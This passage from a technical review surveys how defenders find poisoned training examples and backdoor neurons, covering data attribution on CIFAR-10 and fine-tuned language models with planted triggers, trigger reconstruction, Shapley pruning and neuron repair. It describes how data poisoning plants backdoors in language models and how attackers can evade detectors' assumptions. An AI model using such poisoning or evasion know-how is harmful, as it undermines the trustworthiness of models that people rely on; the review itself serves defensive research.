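Many experiments stop after step 2, because researchers who planted the poison can check the ranking directly. They can measure precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. Both metrics measure how well the method retrieves poisoned examples, but only steps 3 and 4 test whether the flagged examples caused the backdoor.

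### Random subsets of the training data

The average marginal effect, the subsampling estimator from 2022, retrieved poisoned examples well. Lin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images, using a 5×5-pixel red square as the trigger. When they trained every model from scratch, precision averaged 96.9% and recall 54.4% over several triggered queries. Fine-tuning instead cut the time per model from 108.5 seconds to 7.9. With fine-tuning and 50% more models, recall rose to 87.1% at about the same precision. At those speeds, training from scratch takes about 16 days of computing, and fine-tuning the larger set of models takes about 41 hours.

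The results depended heavily on the details of the estimator. Recall fell to 3.2% when every run included each image with probability 0.5, although that test also used half as many models. At the same recall, fitting a LASSO regression gave 88.3% precision, while comparing averages gave 28.5%.

Starting from a query also lets a defender separate one backdoor from another. Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors in the same dataset, each with its own trigger position and 20 poisoned images. For queries from each attack, their method flagged that attack's poisoned images with 96% to 97% precision and 66% to 90% recall. SCAn, a defence that looks for outliers, put nearly all the poisoned images in one group, along with many clean ones.

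Removing the flagged images might not remove the backdoor, even when precision is high. At 54.4% recall, about 23 of the 50 poisoned images stay in the training set, and another of Lin and colleagues' attacks used the same kind of trigger with only 20 poisoned images. A defender would probably want to combine the images flagged by several queries before retraining.

### When a feature counts as a backdoor

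Without a triggered query, it is harder to define what to search for. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender can't tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then biased towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Pasting a tennis ball into another picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers have the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

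Existing defences all rely on some assumption of this kind. Outlier detectors assume that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network, and other methods assume that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples don't improve clean accuracy. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. The argument is convincing for a defender who has only the dataset, but it doesn't account for one who already knows that a particular output is wrong or that some of the data came from a doubtful source.

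Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples with some feature, when exactly k other training examples have that feature. The feature's strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

They assume that, at a particular k, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in equally many examples. They reason that an attack that works with all p poisoned examples fails with none, so g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger. However, g could still be flat at the k the defender tests, and this weakens the argument.

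The search for the strongest feature used 100,000 models per experiment, each trained on a random subset of CIFAR-10, to fit a datamodel for every training image. Together, the datamodels form a matrix that estimates how much including image i raises the margin on image j. Poisoned images raise one another's margins, so they form a block of large entries. Every training image serves as a query, so the defender doesn't need a triggered input.

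Finding the best block exactly is computationally infeasible, so Khaddaj and colleagues started with a random set of images and kept swapping one image for another as long as this improved the block's score. They repeated the search 1,000 times for each of several block sizes, then ranked the images by how often they appeared in the final blocks, giving more weight to smaller blocks.

They measured the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, so a random ranking would score 50%. They checked the strongest-feature assumption by giving the method the true set of poisoned images. AUROC was at least 97% in seven of eight attacks. In the other, where 5% of the images were poisoned, it was 60.9%. Random halves of that dataset contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's strength was essentially zero. When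 the subsets were 30% of the dataset instead, AUROC rose to 99.3%.

The actual search, which wasn't given the poisoned set, scored between 74.4% and 95.5%. Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the top 10% of the ranking (20% in the difficult case) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images was at least 83.1% in all eight experiments, up from as low as 10.7%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

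Removal worked even in the experiment with the lowest AUROC, where accuracy on triggered images rose from 49.6% to 84.1%. AUROC would have been above 91% if all 750 poisoned images had been among the 5,000 removed, so removal apparently broke this backdoor even though some poisoned images probably stayed in the training set. However, a rival defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, kept more clean accuracy in all eight experiments and did better on triggered images in six. It did worse on triggered images in the other two, both clean-label attacks, and in one of them it left accuracy at 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for removal.

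### Ranking examples after one training run

Retraining thousands of times is out of reach for a large language model, so recent methods mostly work from a single training run. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use only the final model. They approximate the network near its trained weights with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance. Their score, InfoLoss, measures how much less certain the prediction on the query becomes without a set of training examples S:

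InfoLoss(S) = ½ ln(variance without S / variance with S).

If leaving out 50 images doubles the variance, their score is about 0.35. In this approximation the variance depends on the images but not on their labels.

Tailor and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10 with a different 3×3 pattern for each of the ten classes. They poisoned 1% of the training set, or 50 images per class, by adding the class's pattern to each image and changing its label to the next class in the list. The attack worked almost every time, and accuracy on clean images didn't change. For each triggered query, the task was to find the 50 poisoned images from the same original class, which had the same pattern.

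| Ranking method | Recall in the top 50 |
|---|---|
| InfoLoss | 100% |
| Similarity of activations in the second-to-last layer | 98.5% |
| InfoGain, a faster relative of InfoLoss | 97.4% |
| Influence functions with a K-FAC-type approximation | 5.8% |
| Dot product of gradients | 1.0% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Random | 1.1% |

InfoLoss found the poisoned images almost perfectly, but simply comparing activations worked nearly as well. The task favored any method that looks for similar images, because the query and the correct answers shared both a trigger and an original class. The random baseline found 1.1% of the targets, which suggests that the search covered only about 5,000 images, since picking 50 from all 50,000 would find 0.1% on average. Tailor and colleagues limited the candidates to one label in another experiment, and probably did so here too.

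*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced representation gradient tracing, or RepT, for language models. RepT describes each example with two vectors from one layer of the model. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which indicates how that activation should change to make the desired response more likely. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and the query's.

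The researchers fine-tuned three models released in 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. In 5% of the pairs, they added "TY" to the start of the prompt and changed the sentiment of the response. All three models then responded with the attacker's chosen sentiment to more than 99% of prompts containing the trigger. For each model, an average of at least 99.9% of the 100 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned. The best result from six gradient-based methods and one variant was 9.8%, compared with 5% expected from random selection.

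LESS, one of the six gradient methods, did well when the task was to find harmful instructions in the same kind of dataset. More than 90% of its top ten examples were correct in all three models. Li and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' failure on the backdoor to the close similarity between clean and poisoned examples. They also found that short responses produce larger gradients, so a dot product can rank an example highly just because its response is short.

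RepT's near-perfect score is impressive next to those baselines, but every poisoned prompt and every query began with "TY", so a text search for those letters would presumably have found the poisoned examples too.

### Asking about the right part of the output

A text search can't isolate the poisoned examples if the trigger also appears in harmless ones. Largely the same group tested this case a year later in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model from 2025, on science questions with written explanations. The model answered wrongly when a prompt mentioned both a "Review Set" and a "calibration protocol", but still answered correctly when the same protocol appeared with a "Practice Set". The 5,000 training examples included 500 poisoned ones and 500 with the trigger in the harmless context. Both phrases came with varying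 code words so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed string.

The finished model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of triggered questions in the active context, and its accuracy was about 94% when either the trigger or the active context was missing. The researchers then ranked the training data with four gradient methods and four choices of V:

- the average loss over the whole response;
- the average loss over the explanation only;
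- the logit (raw score) of the attacker's answer;
- the margin between that answer and the strongest alternative.

The reported metric is AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scored 0.105. TracIn, which estimates influence from checkpoints saved during training, scored 0.872 when it measured influence on the answer logit, 0.782 on the margin, 0.481 on the loss over the whole response, and 0.104 on the loss over the explanation.

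The poisoned examples kept their original explanations, which contained no sign of the attack. One example includes a correct explanation that a mug is not a living thing, but its answer identifies the mug as the living thing. In a 60-token response, the answer letter has one sixtieth of the weight in the average loss, and the loss on the other 59 tokens measures how well the model writes explanations.

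The choice of query mattered just as much. With TracIn and the logit of the attacker's answer, switching to a question without the trigger lowered AUPRC from 0.872 to 0.308. Also switching to the logit of the correct answer lowered it to 0.165. Clean questions are weak queries here for much the same reason that clean loss is a weak score.

Querying TracIn with a triggered question and its right answer gave an AUPRC of only 0.061. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* attributes this failure to a mismatched query, but the score is close to the minimum. If all 500 poisoned examples ranked last among 5,000, AUPRC would be about 0.052. TracIn had therefore put nearly all the poisoned examples at the bottom, as examples that work against the right answer. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's intended answer could search this ranking from the bottom up.

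TracIn also worked better with the answer logit than with the whole-response loss on two models from 2024. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.855 with the logit and 0.246 with the loss. On Llama-3.1-8B, which learned the backdoor less reliably, it scored 0.464 and 0.115, and plain activation similarity scored higher than either, at 0.626.

### Removing the flagged examples

The researchers also carried out steps 3 and 4. For each method, they removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained Qwen3-8B with the same settings and random seed. They repeated this for three seeds.

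| Ranking | Share of the poison it found | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Gradient similarity in the final model, answer logit | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| Similarity of activations | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| TracIn, whole-response loss | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of the poison | 100% | 5.0% |

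This is strong evidence that TracIn, given a suitable V, found examples that caused the backdoor. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed. Removing the 500 harmless examples with the trigger left attack success at 81.1%, so the trigger text alone wasn't responsible.

The effect was far from proportional to the amount of poison removed. Removing 22% of it did almost nothing. Removing 75% worked as well as removing all of it, even though about 125 poisoned examples remained in the data. Near 50%, the results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 35 and 41 points. This would be expected if the backdoor forms only above some threshold amount of poison and the three runs fell on different sides of it.

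LESS with the whole-response loss doesn't fit this pattern. It found only 11.3% of the poison, barely more than a random selection, but average attack success fell to 62.0%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Perhaps one of the three models happened not to learn the backdoor properly. A single retrained model that no longer responds to the trigger is therefore weak evidence that the removed examples were the poisoned ones.

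### Why the rankings disagree

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* also gives a formula that helps to explain these differences. For one small gradient step on a training example z, the predicted change in V on the query q is

−η · s_V(q)ᵀ K(q, z) s_L(z).

Here η is the step size, s_V(q) is the gradient of V with respect to the model's outputs on the query q, and s_L(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the outputs on z. The matrix K measures how much an update on z affects the outputs on q. Similarity methods use something like K alone, while gradient methods also use s_V(q) and s_L(z).

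The last factor can be tiny for poisoned examples. With cross-entropy loss, its entry for the training label is the model's probability for that label minus 1. If the model has learned to give the attacker's label a probability of 0.999 on a poisoned image, the entry is −0.001. For an ordinary image whose label gets a probability of 0.5, the entry is −0.5, which is 500 times larger in magnitude. When an attack succeeds, a gradient taken at the end of training may therefore be too small to reveal the poisoned examples.

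This explanation would fit TracIn's results, since TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, from when the model was still learning the poisoned examples. In the Qwen3 experiment, TracIn scored 0.872 with the answer logit, compared with 0.221 for gradient similarity in the final model. The explanation would also help account for the failure of gradient methods in Tailor and colleagues' test, since InfoLoss and activation similarity don't use the training loss. Nobody seems to have tested it directly on a backdoor.

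The first factor has a similar problem when V is the loss over a long response. Once the backdoor has made the model confident of the wrong answer, the loss has almost no gradient at that token, so less predictable words in the explanation dominate the ranking. The logit's gradient with respect to itself is constant, so the model's confidence doesn't shrink it.

Shared text affects K. If a clean and a poisoned example have nearly the same prompt and explanation, updates on them will affect the query similarly, and the difference lies in s_L(z). In a related test without a trigger, the researchers looked for training examples with wrong answers. Similarity of activations alone gave an AUPRC of 0.100, the same as chance, but adding both gradient factors raised it to 0.984. RepT's combination of an activation with a gradient may work for the same reason. Gradients can sometimes distinguish examples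 with closely matched text. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient similarity to a model's harmful outputs ranked insecure code above matched secure code 60% of the time in one model and 87% in another.

Retrieval and removal tests can also disagree because they measure different things. In a separate experiment, Tailor and colleagues removed the examples ranked highest for ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and counted how many of those images the retrained network misclassified. TRAK did nearly as well as InfoLoss, although it had found less than 1% of the poison in the backdoor test. When poisoned examples are redundant, each has almost no leave-one-out influence, so a method that estimates this influence accurately might not retrieve them. A method that finds similar examples can also retrieve every poisoned one without measuring influence.

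### From poisoned examples to neurons

Finding the poisoned examples helps locate backdoor neurons mainly because the examples reveal the trigger. A defender who notices a yellow square on every flagged stop sign can paste the square onto clean images and measure the attack success rate while ablating neurons.

The ranking itself doesn't locate those neurons. Two networks trained on the same poisoned data from different random starting weights could detect the square with different filters, even if the same examples were responsible in both. Retraining without the poisoned examples doesn't locate the neurons either, because it produces a new network and doesn't explain the old one.

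The success of activation similarity is a slightly more direct clue. If activations in the second-to-last layer are enough to match a triggered query with poisoned images, that layer probably carries information about the trigger. The match doesn't show which neurons carry it, or whether the output depends on them. RepT also selects a layer, but it picks the one whose activations differ most from those of the layer before, which could be far from where the model recognises "TY".

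The lesson about V probably applies to neurons. If a backdoor changes only the answer letter, ranking neurons by their effect on the loss over the whole response would mostly find neurons that help write the explanation.

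## Locating backdoor neurons in image classifiers with triggered inputs

A defender who knows the trigger can run the same image through the network with and without it and score how much each component matters in each case. The defender then looks for components that matter only when the trigger is present.

The triggered score isn't enough by itself, because a network also needs its ordinary filters to process a triggered image. Suppose ablating filter A lowers the attack success rate by 60 points and clean accuracy by 50, while ablating filter B lowers the attack success rate by 40 points and doesn't change clean accuracy. Ranking by the drop in attack success rate puts A first, but subtracting the drop in clean accuracy puts B first, with 40 points to A's 10. This subtraction favors silent components, because ablating them has no effect on clean accuracy.

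### Ten pairs of images

COAR-Edit, which Shah and colleagues built on their subsampling estimator COAR, makes this comparison for each filter. To test it on a backdoor, they added a small blue square to the upper left corner of half of CIFAR-10's airplane images without changing the labels. Adding the square to test images cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 89% to 37%. The backdoor was fairly weak, since the model still classified more than a third of the triggered images correctly.

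They took ten training images, with and without the square, and ran COAR on all twenty. This gave each filter ten weights from triggered images and ten from clean ones, which they compared with a t-statistic:

τ(i) = (μ_T − μ_C) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_C²/n_C).

Here μ_T and σ_T² are the mean and variance of filter i's weights over the n_T triggered images, and μ_C, σ_C² and n_C are the corresponding values for the clean images. V is the correct-class margin, so filters that support the backdoor have a negative τ.

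Suppose a filter's weights average −0.4 on the triggered images, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0 on the clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its τ is −5.7. If another filter's weights average −0.6 on the triggered images and −0.1 on the clean ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, its τ is only −1.4, although the difference between its averages is larger. A filter therefore ranks higher when its weights are consistent across images. A filter with a trivial effect can also rank high. One that averages −0.01 on triggered images, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and has no effect on clean ones would have a τ of −6.3. Sampling noise in COAR's weights probably makes such a small spread rare, but it would be sensible to check the effect size too.

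Shah and colleagues ablated the 25 filters with the most negative τ, about 1% of all filters. Accuracy on triggered images rose to 84%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The correlation between the network's outputs on the same image with and without the blue square rose from 0.41 to 0.92. They did no further training, so the improvement must come from the ablation. The choice of filters probably mattered too, because ablating a random 1% has little effect on this kind of network. In saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a filter, the ablated filters appeared to respond to the square.

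This is good evidence for one network and one trigger. Shah and colleagues don't compare COAR-Edit with a simpler ranking in this experiment, so it isn't clear that the defender needs 50,000 ablated networks. Comparing each filter's average activation with and without the square might have found mostly the same filters.

Shah and colleagues also knew the trigger, but another of their experiments suggests that an imitation can be good enough. They studied typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes an image classifier name the word instead of the object. Nobody had planted this weakness, so it isn't strictly a backdoor. They used synthetic text to choose which components to ablate in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Ablating those components raised accuracy from 51% to 89% on pictures with synthetic text, and from 54% to 86% on pictures with real text.

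### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it from the network. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) search, for each class, for the smallest pattern that moves any image into that class. They do this because a small patch is enough for the attacker's target class, while other classes usually need a much larger pattern.

The search replaces each pixel x with

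x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ,

where Δ is the pattern's colour at that pixel and m, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the pattern covers the original. The values of m form the mask. For each class, gradient descent looks for the Δ and m that minimise

loss(class, f(x′)) + λ Σ m

over a set of clean images, where f is the network. The loss falls when the network assigns the altered images to the chosen class, and the second term keeps the mask small. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

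The defender then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 16, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826 gives about 18.5, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest mask is 81.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 81.5/18.5, or 4.4. Wang and colleagues treat a small mask with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. In their tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all the matching clean networks had an index below 2.

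Searching all 1,283 classes of a face recogniser took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues reduce this time by stopping each search early, then finishing the search only for the most suspicious classes.

The reconstructed trigger may not look like the real one, because the search is for the smallest pattern that works. For locating neurons, whether both patterns activate the same neurons matters more than whether they look alike.

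### Shapley Pruning

Guan and colleagues used reconstructed triggers to rank neurons in 2021. Their method, Shapley Pruning, has four steps:

1. Reconstruct a trigger for every class, and take the smallest as the attacker's.
2. Add it to the available clean images, which may be as few as one per class.
3. Estimate each neuron's Shapley value, with attack success rate on these images as V.
4. Ablate the neurons with the highest values, then fine-tune the network on the clean images.

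Step 3 uses random orders, like Neuron Shapley, but only about 50 of them. Guan and colleagues abandon an order once the attack success rate falls below a threshold such as 20%. They record nothing for the neurons they haven't reached, whereas Ghorbani and Zou record a contribution of 0 for each unreached filter. This makes a considerable difference with so few orders. Suppose the attack fails once 10% of the neurons are gone. Guan and colleagues would then reach the average neuron in five of the 50 orders, but they might reach one neuron twice and an equally important one nine times. If missing measurements counted as zeros, the second neuron would score 4.5 times as high as the first purely by chance.

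They also draw the orders differently, using a rule called epsilon-greedy. After an initial period of random orders, they pick the next neuron to ablate from the current top group with probability 1 − ε, and from the remaining neurons with probability ε. Neurons that already look important are therefore ablated early and measured more often.

This could help with redundant neurons such as t and u, since the sampler rarely ablates both before the attack fails when it uses random orders. Once both are in the top group, the sampler ablates them early, and the one it ablates second gets the credit. But the result is no longer a true Shapley value, which gives every order equal weight. A redundant neuron that scored 0 in the random period might also never enter the top group.

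To test the sampler, Guan and colleagues ran it for 50 orders and compared its top 50 neurons with a reference ranking from 5,000 orders. The reference's top 70 included 46 of them, compared with 27 for the bandit algorithm that Ghorbani and Zou used. Much of the gap comes from the bandit algorithm's reliance on the Bernstein bound. With δ = 0.05, the bound's second term alone is 0.18 after 50 samples, far larger than most neurons' values, so the algorithm can rule out almost no neurons.

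The repairs worked well even with one clean image per class. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Trigger and task | Before | Repair with reconstructed trigger | Repair with real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 86.05%, 99.57% | 85.63%, 0.06% | 85.66%, 0.03% |
| Warped image, road signs | 98.21%, 98.10% | 97.54%, 0.93% | 97.73%, 0.32% |
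| Pair of glasses, faces | 98.39%, 100% | 95.94%, 0.60% | 97.26%, 0.08% |
| Coloured square, road signs (ResNet-18) | 95.17%, 100% | 92.25%, 0.48% | 92.71%, 0.20% |

In Guan and colleagues' ten tests, knowing the real trigger instead of reconstructing it improved accuracy by at most 1.32 points. This is most surprising for warped images, because that attack distorts the whole picture in a way that varies between images, while the search looks for one fixed pattern. The reconstructed pattern probably activated some of the same neurons as the warping. Guan and colleagues needed to ablate only about 1% of the neurons, compared with about 25% for Fine-Pruning, which ranks neurons by their activation on clean inputs. For road signs, reconstructing the trigger took about 11 minutes and estimating the Shapley values took about 10.

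### Working without clean images

When a defender has a network but no images, Guan and colleagues reconstruct the images too. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of the signals that passed through them in training. Their method searches for images that the network assigns to a chosen class and that produce similar means and variances. Poisoned images are usually a small share of the training data, so they should hardly affect the stored values.

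Reconstructed pictures aren't as good as real ones, and ablating neurons by attack value alone reduced accuracy more. Guan and colleagues therefore combined the attack and accuracy values, as described earlier, to select only neurons that are among both the top k for the attack and the bottom l for accuracy. In the earlier example, this would select filter B but not filter A.

On CIFAR-10, the mixed score lowered attack success from 100% to 0.90% and accuracy from 86.51% to 83.04%. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, attack success fell from 99.98% to 0.89% and accuracy from 62.08% to 59.51%. The rule spares hybrid filters, which both tasks use, so it could leave part of a backdoor in place, though that evidently wasn't a serious problem in these tests.

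### When the reconstruction is wrong

A reconstructed trigger can work perfectly and still have nothing to do with the backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a search that produced a near-perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the reconstructed pattern looked like an airplane, which would explain why the network classified it as one. Ranking neurons by how much they contribute to this pattern's effect would find airplane detectors. Ablating them would destroy the network's ability to recognise airplanes and probably leave the real backdoor intact. If the other nine classes were unaffected, average accuracy would fall by at most about 10 points, so a defender should check the accuracy of each class separately.

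The search can also find the wrong target class when the attacker changes the shape of the trigger. *InverTune* (2025) guesses the target class with a small adversarial patch, then uses a reconstructed trigger to find the compromised parts of models like CLIP. *GARD* (2026) tests this method on an attack whose target was "banana". With the attack's original local trigger, the method correctly identified "banana", which accounted for 76% of the model's predictions. With a pattern that covered the whole image, it identified "screen" instead, and the repair failed. The new pattern had implanted a working backdoor, since the modified attack succeeded 93.77% of the time before the repair.

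Most searches rely on assumptions about the attack. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that they rely on the trigger working on images of every class. An attacker can break this assumption by training the network to respond to the trigger only on, say, stop signs. Another common assumption is that the trigger is small. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020), the trigger was a large pair of sunglasses, and Neural Cleanse produced patterns of the wrong size, shape and colour. *BEAGLE* (2023) found more generally that a search designed for one type of attack may fail on another, which is a problem for a defender who doesn't know the type.

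Evidence from a larger set of tests is mixed. In TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors, teams tested their methods over many rounds with different models and attacks. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger reconstruction performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds but had trouble when several triggers led to the same target class or when the trigger looked like an ordinary feature of the data.

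A reconstructed trigger that looks little like the real one may still be good enough to locate the backdoor neurons if it activates the backdoor. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites work showing that patterns quite different from the planted trigger can do so. An attacker can make this less likely by training the network not to respond to near-copies of the trigger. A defender who has never seen the real trigger has no direct way to check whether a reconstruction is good enough.

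### Triggered inputs from an attack in progress

Once an attacker starts using the backdoor, the defender may have real triggered inputs mixed with ordinary ones. In *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He (2023) tried to repair a network with only 100 unlabelled images, about 10 of them triggered.

Their main method must first identify which images are triggered. For each image, it ablates neurons that are highly active on that image but have little influence on the batch as a whole, and counts how many of the 100 predictions change. If the image contains the trigger, this should disable the backdoor, so the predictions for the other triggered images should change too. The six images with the highest counts are taken as the triggered set.

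The researchers then estimate two values for each neuron, using 40 random orders. The attack value uses the six suspected images, and the accuracy value uses all 100. Since nobody has labelled the images, they treat the original network's predictions as the correct answers. For accuracy, they average the absolute size of each contribution so that positive and negative effects can't cancel. As in the 2021 mixed score, they ablate neurons with high attack values and low accuracy values. They don't fine-tune the network, partly because a few undetected triggered images could preserve the backdoor.

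The accuracy value is flawed because about 10 of the 100 "correct" answers are the attacker's. Disabling the backdoor changes those answers, which looks like a loss of up to 10 points in accuracy. A pure backdoor neuron can therefore seem useful, so the cut-off for a low accuracy value has to be loose enough to include it.

The method worked on a ResNet for CIFAR-10. The researchers then replaced each part of the method in turn to see whether it was necessary. The results are averages over seven attacks.

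| Images for the attack score | Ranking of neurons | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | none | 88.2% | 92.3% |
| Suspected triggered images | Shapley values | 2.3% | 89.7% |
| Suspected triggered images | activation | 16.4% | 88.2% |
| Random images from the batch | Shapley values | 65.2% | 83.7% |

Choosing triggered images mattered most. About nine in ten random images are clean, so ranking neurons with them mostly identifies those that support ordinary classification. The same problem occurred on another architecture, VGG19, where the TeCo detector did no better than chance. Attack success after the repair averaged 65.6% with TeCo, compared with 2.6% with the researchers' own detector.

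Ranking neurons by Shapley value worked better on average than ranking them by activation, but the advantage came mainly from three attacks. For a simple patch trigger, ranking by activation left attack success at 51.5%, compared with 2.5% for Shapley values. For two other attacks, activation did slightly better. A defender might reasonably try the activation ranking first, since it takes much less computation.

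The method worked less well when triggers were rare. With 1% of inputs triggered, the researchers pooled 20 batches, or 2,000 images, and combined both detectors. Attack success fell to 5.7%, but accuracy also fell, to 84.5%. An attacker who used the trigger only once a month would be even harder to catch this way. The method also needs triggered inputs, so it can only work after an attack has begun.

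### Comparing with a clean version of the network

SHARPEN, the method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, runs triggered images through the backdoored network and a clean version of it. In each network, it estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output using Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in one backward pass. A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its two contributions. SHARPEN picks the layers with the largest average difference, then the neurons with the highest scores within them.

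The backdoored network has to be trained from the clean one, because neurons in separately trained networks would not correspond to each other. SHARPEN's developers trained each network on clean data for 100 passes, then for 10 more on data in which 10% of the images were poisoned, so neuron 42 before the attack corresponds to neuron 42 after it.

Requiring a clean version of the same network severely limits the method as a defence, because anyone who has one could use it instead. Comparing the two networks makes more sense when a supplier has adapted a trusted network to a new task and the buyer wants to keep what the adapted network learned. The comparison is also useful in research, where the investigator planted the backdoor and wants to know what changed.

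A high score doesn't always mean that a neuron carries the trigger signal. In one example, a channel that responded strongly to the main object in the clean network contributed much less after the attack. Because the score is an absolute difference, a neuron that lost its normal role can score as high as one that gained a new role. Ablating a neuron that lost its normal role wouldn't remove the backdoor.

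SHARPEN changes the selected neurons' weights rather than ablating them. It uses CMA-ES, a search procedure that tries random changes and gradually concentrates on the ones that work best, to lower attack success while preserving accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger, attack success fell by 99.12% of its original value, from 97.25% to about 0.9%, and accuracy by 0.60%. The same procedure reduced attack success by only 0.51% when applied to random neurons and by 0.05% when applied to the lowest-ranked neurons.

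The comparison with random neurons is strong evidence that the selection mattered. It would be stronger if the random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones, and it isn't clear that they did. In the example the developers analyse, the final two layers before the output had the highest scores. Changing neurons in those layers may affect the output more than changing random ones elsewhere, whether or not they belong to the backdoor.

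SHARPEN did less well on a larger network, VGG16, which lost 11.3% of its original accuracy when it removed the patch backdoor. The comparisons with rival methods also need some caution, because one rival supposedly raised a network's accuracy by 19.86% from a starting point of 86.89%, which would put it above 100%.

### Did the ranking do the work?

These methods require quite different knowledge, and only some of them repair the network by ablation alone.

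| Method | Source of triggered inputs | What else the defender needs | What happens to the selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAR-Edit | known trigger | ten labelled images | ablation |
| Shapley Pruning | reconstructed trigger | one clean image per class, or none | ablation, then fine-tuning |
| Test-time repair | attack in progress | 100 unlabelled images | ablation |
| SHARPEN | known trigger | clean images and a clean version of the network | new weights |

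Training after the ablation makes the result harder to interpret, because training can weaken a backdoor even if the defender has found the wrong neurons. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) gives an example from unlearning, in which the defender adds a supposed trigger to images and trains the network to label them correctly. When the defender knew the target class, unlearning lowered attack success to below 30% even with random images as the triggers. Low attack success after such training is therefore weak evidence that the defender found the trigger or its neurons.

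The problem is probably smaller for Shapley Pruning, which fine-tunes on clean images and had only ten of them for CIFAR-10. With the same ten images, Neural Cleanse left attack success at 46%, so a little training evidently wasn't enough to remove that backdoor. Guan and colleagues also found that attack success collapsed after they ablated about 1% of neurons. Still, it would be better to run a direct control by ablating the same number of random neurons, fine-tuning in the same way and comparing the results.

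Even a successful control would only show that ablating the selected set is enough to disable the backdoor. Some of COAR-Edit's 25 filters might have been unnecessary. An investigator could check by restoring them one at a time. Suppose the investigator has ablated t, u and d in the four-neuron network. Restoring t or u brings the backdoor back, but restoring d doesn't. If the backdoor needed both t and u, restoring either alone wouldn't bring it back, so the investigator would also have to ablate each one separately in the intact network. With 25 filters, both checks would take only 50 evaluations, though they could still miss larger groups of interchangeable neurons.

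## Locating backdoor components in language models

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process it in layers. At each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads, which use information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a logit for every possible next token.

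An investigator can ablate an attention head or a neuron much as they would a filter in an image classifier. But the residual stream can also carry a signal spread across thousands of numbers in a fixed pattern, called a direction. To remove that signal, the investigator subtracts the pattern.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn a large set of such directions. They approximate an activation x as

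x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ,

where b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active, which is never below zero. Training favours solutions in which only a few of the thousands of features are active at once. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a trigger phrase.

The score function V is also harder to choose for a language model than for a classifier. A classifier either outputs the attacker's class or doesn't, but a language model can phrase the same refusal in many ways. V might be the probability of one exact response, the gap between the logits of French and English words, or the share of answers that contain a certain sentence.

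### Scoring attention heads

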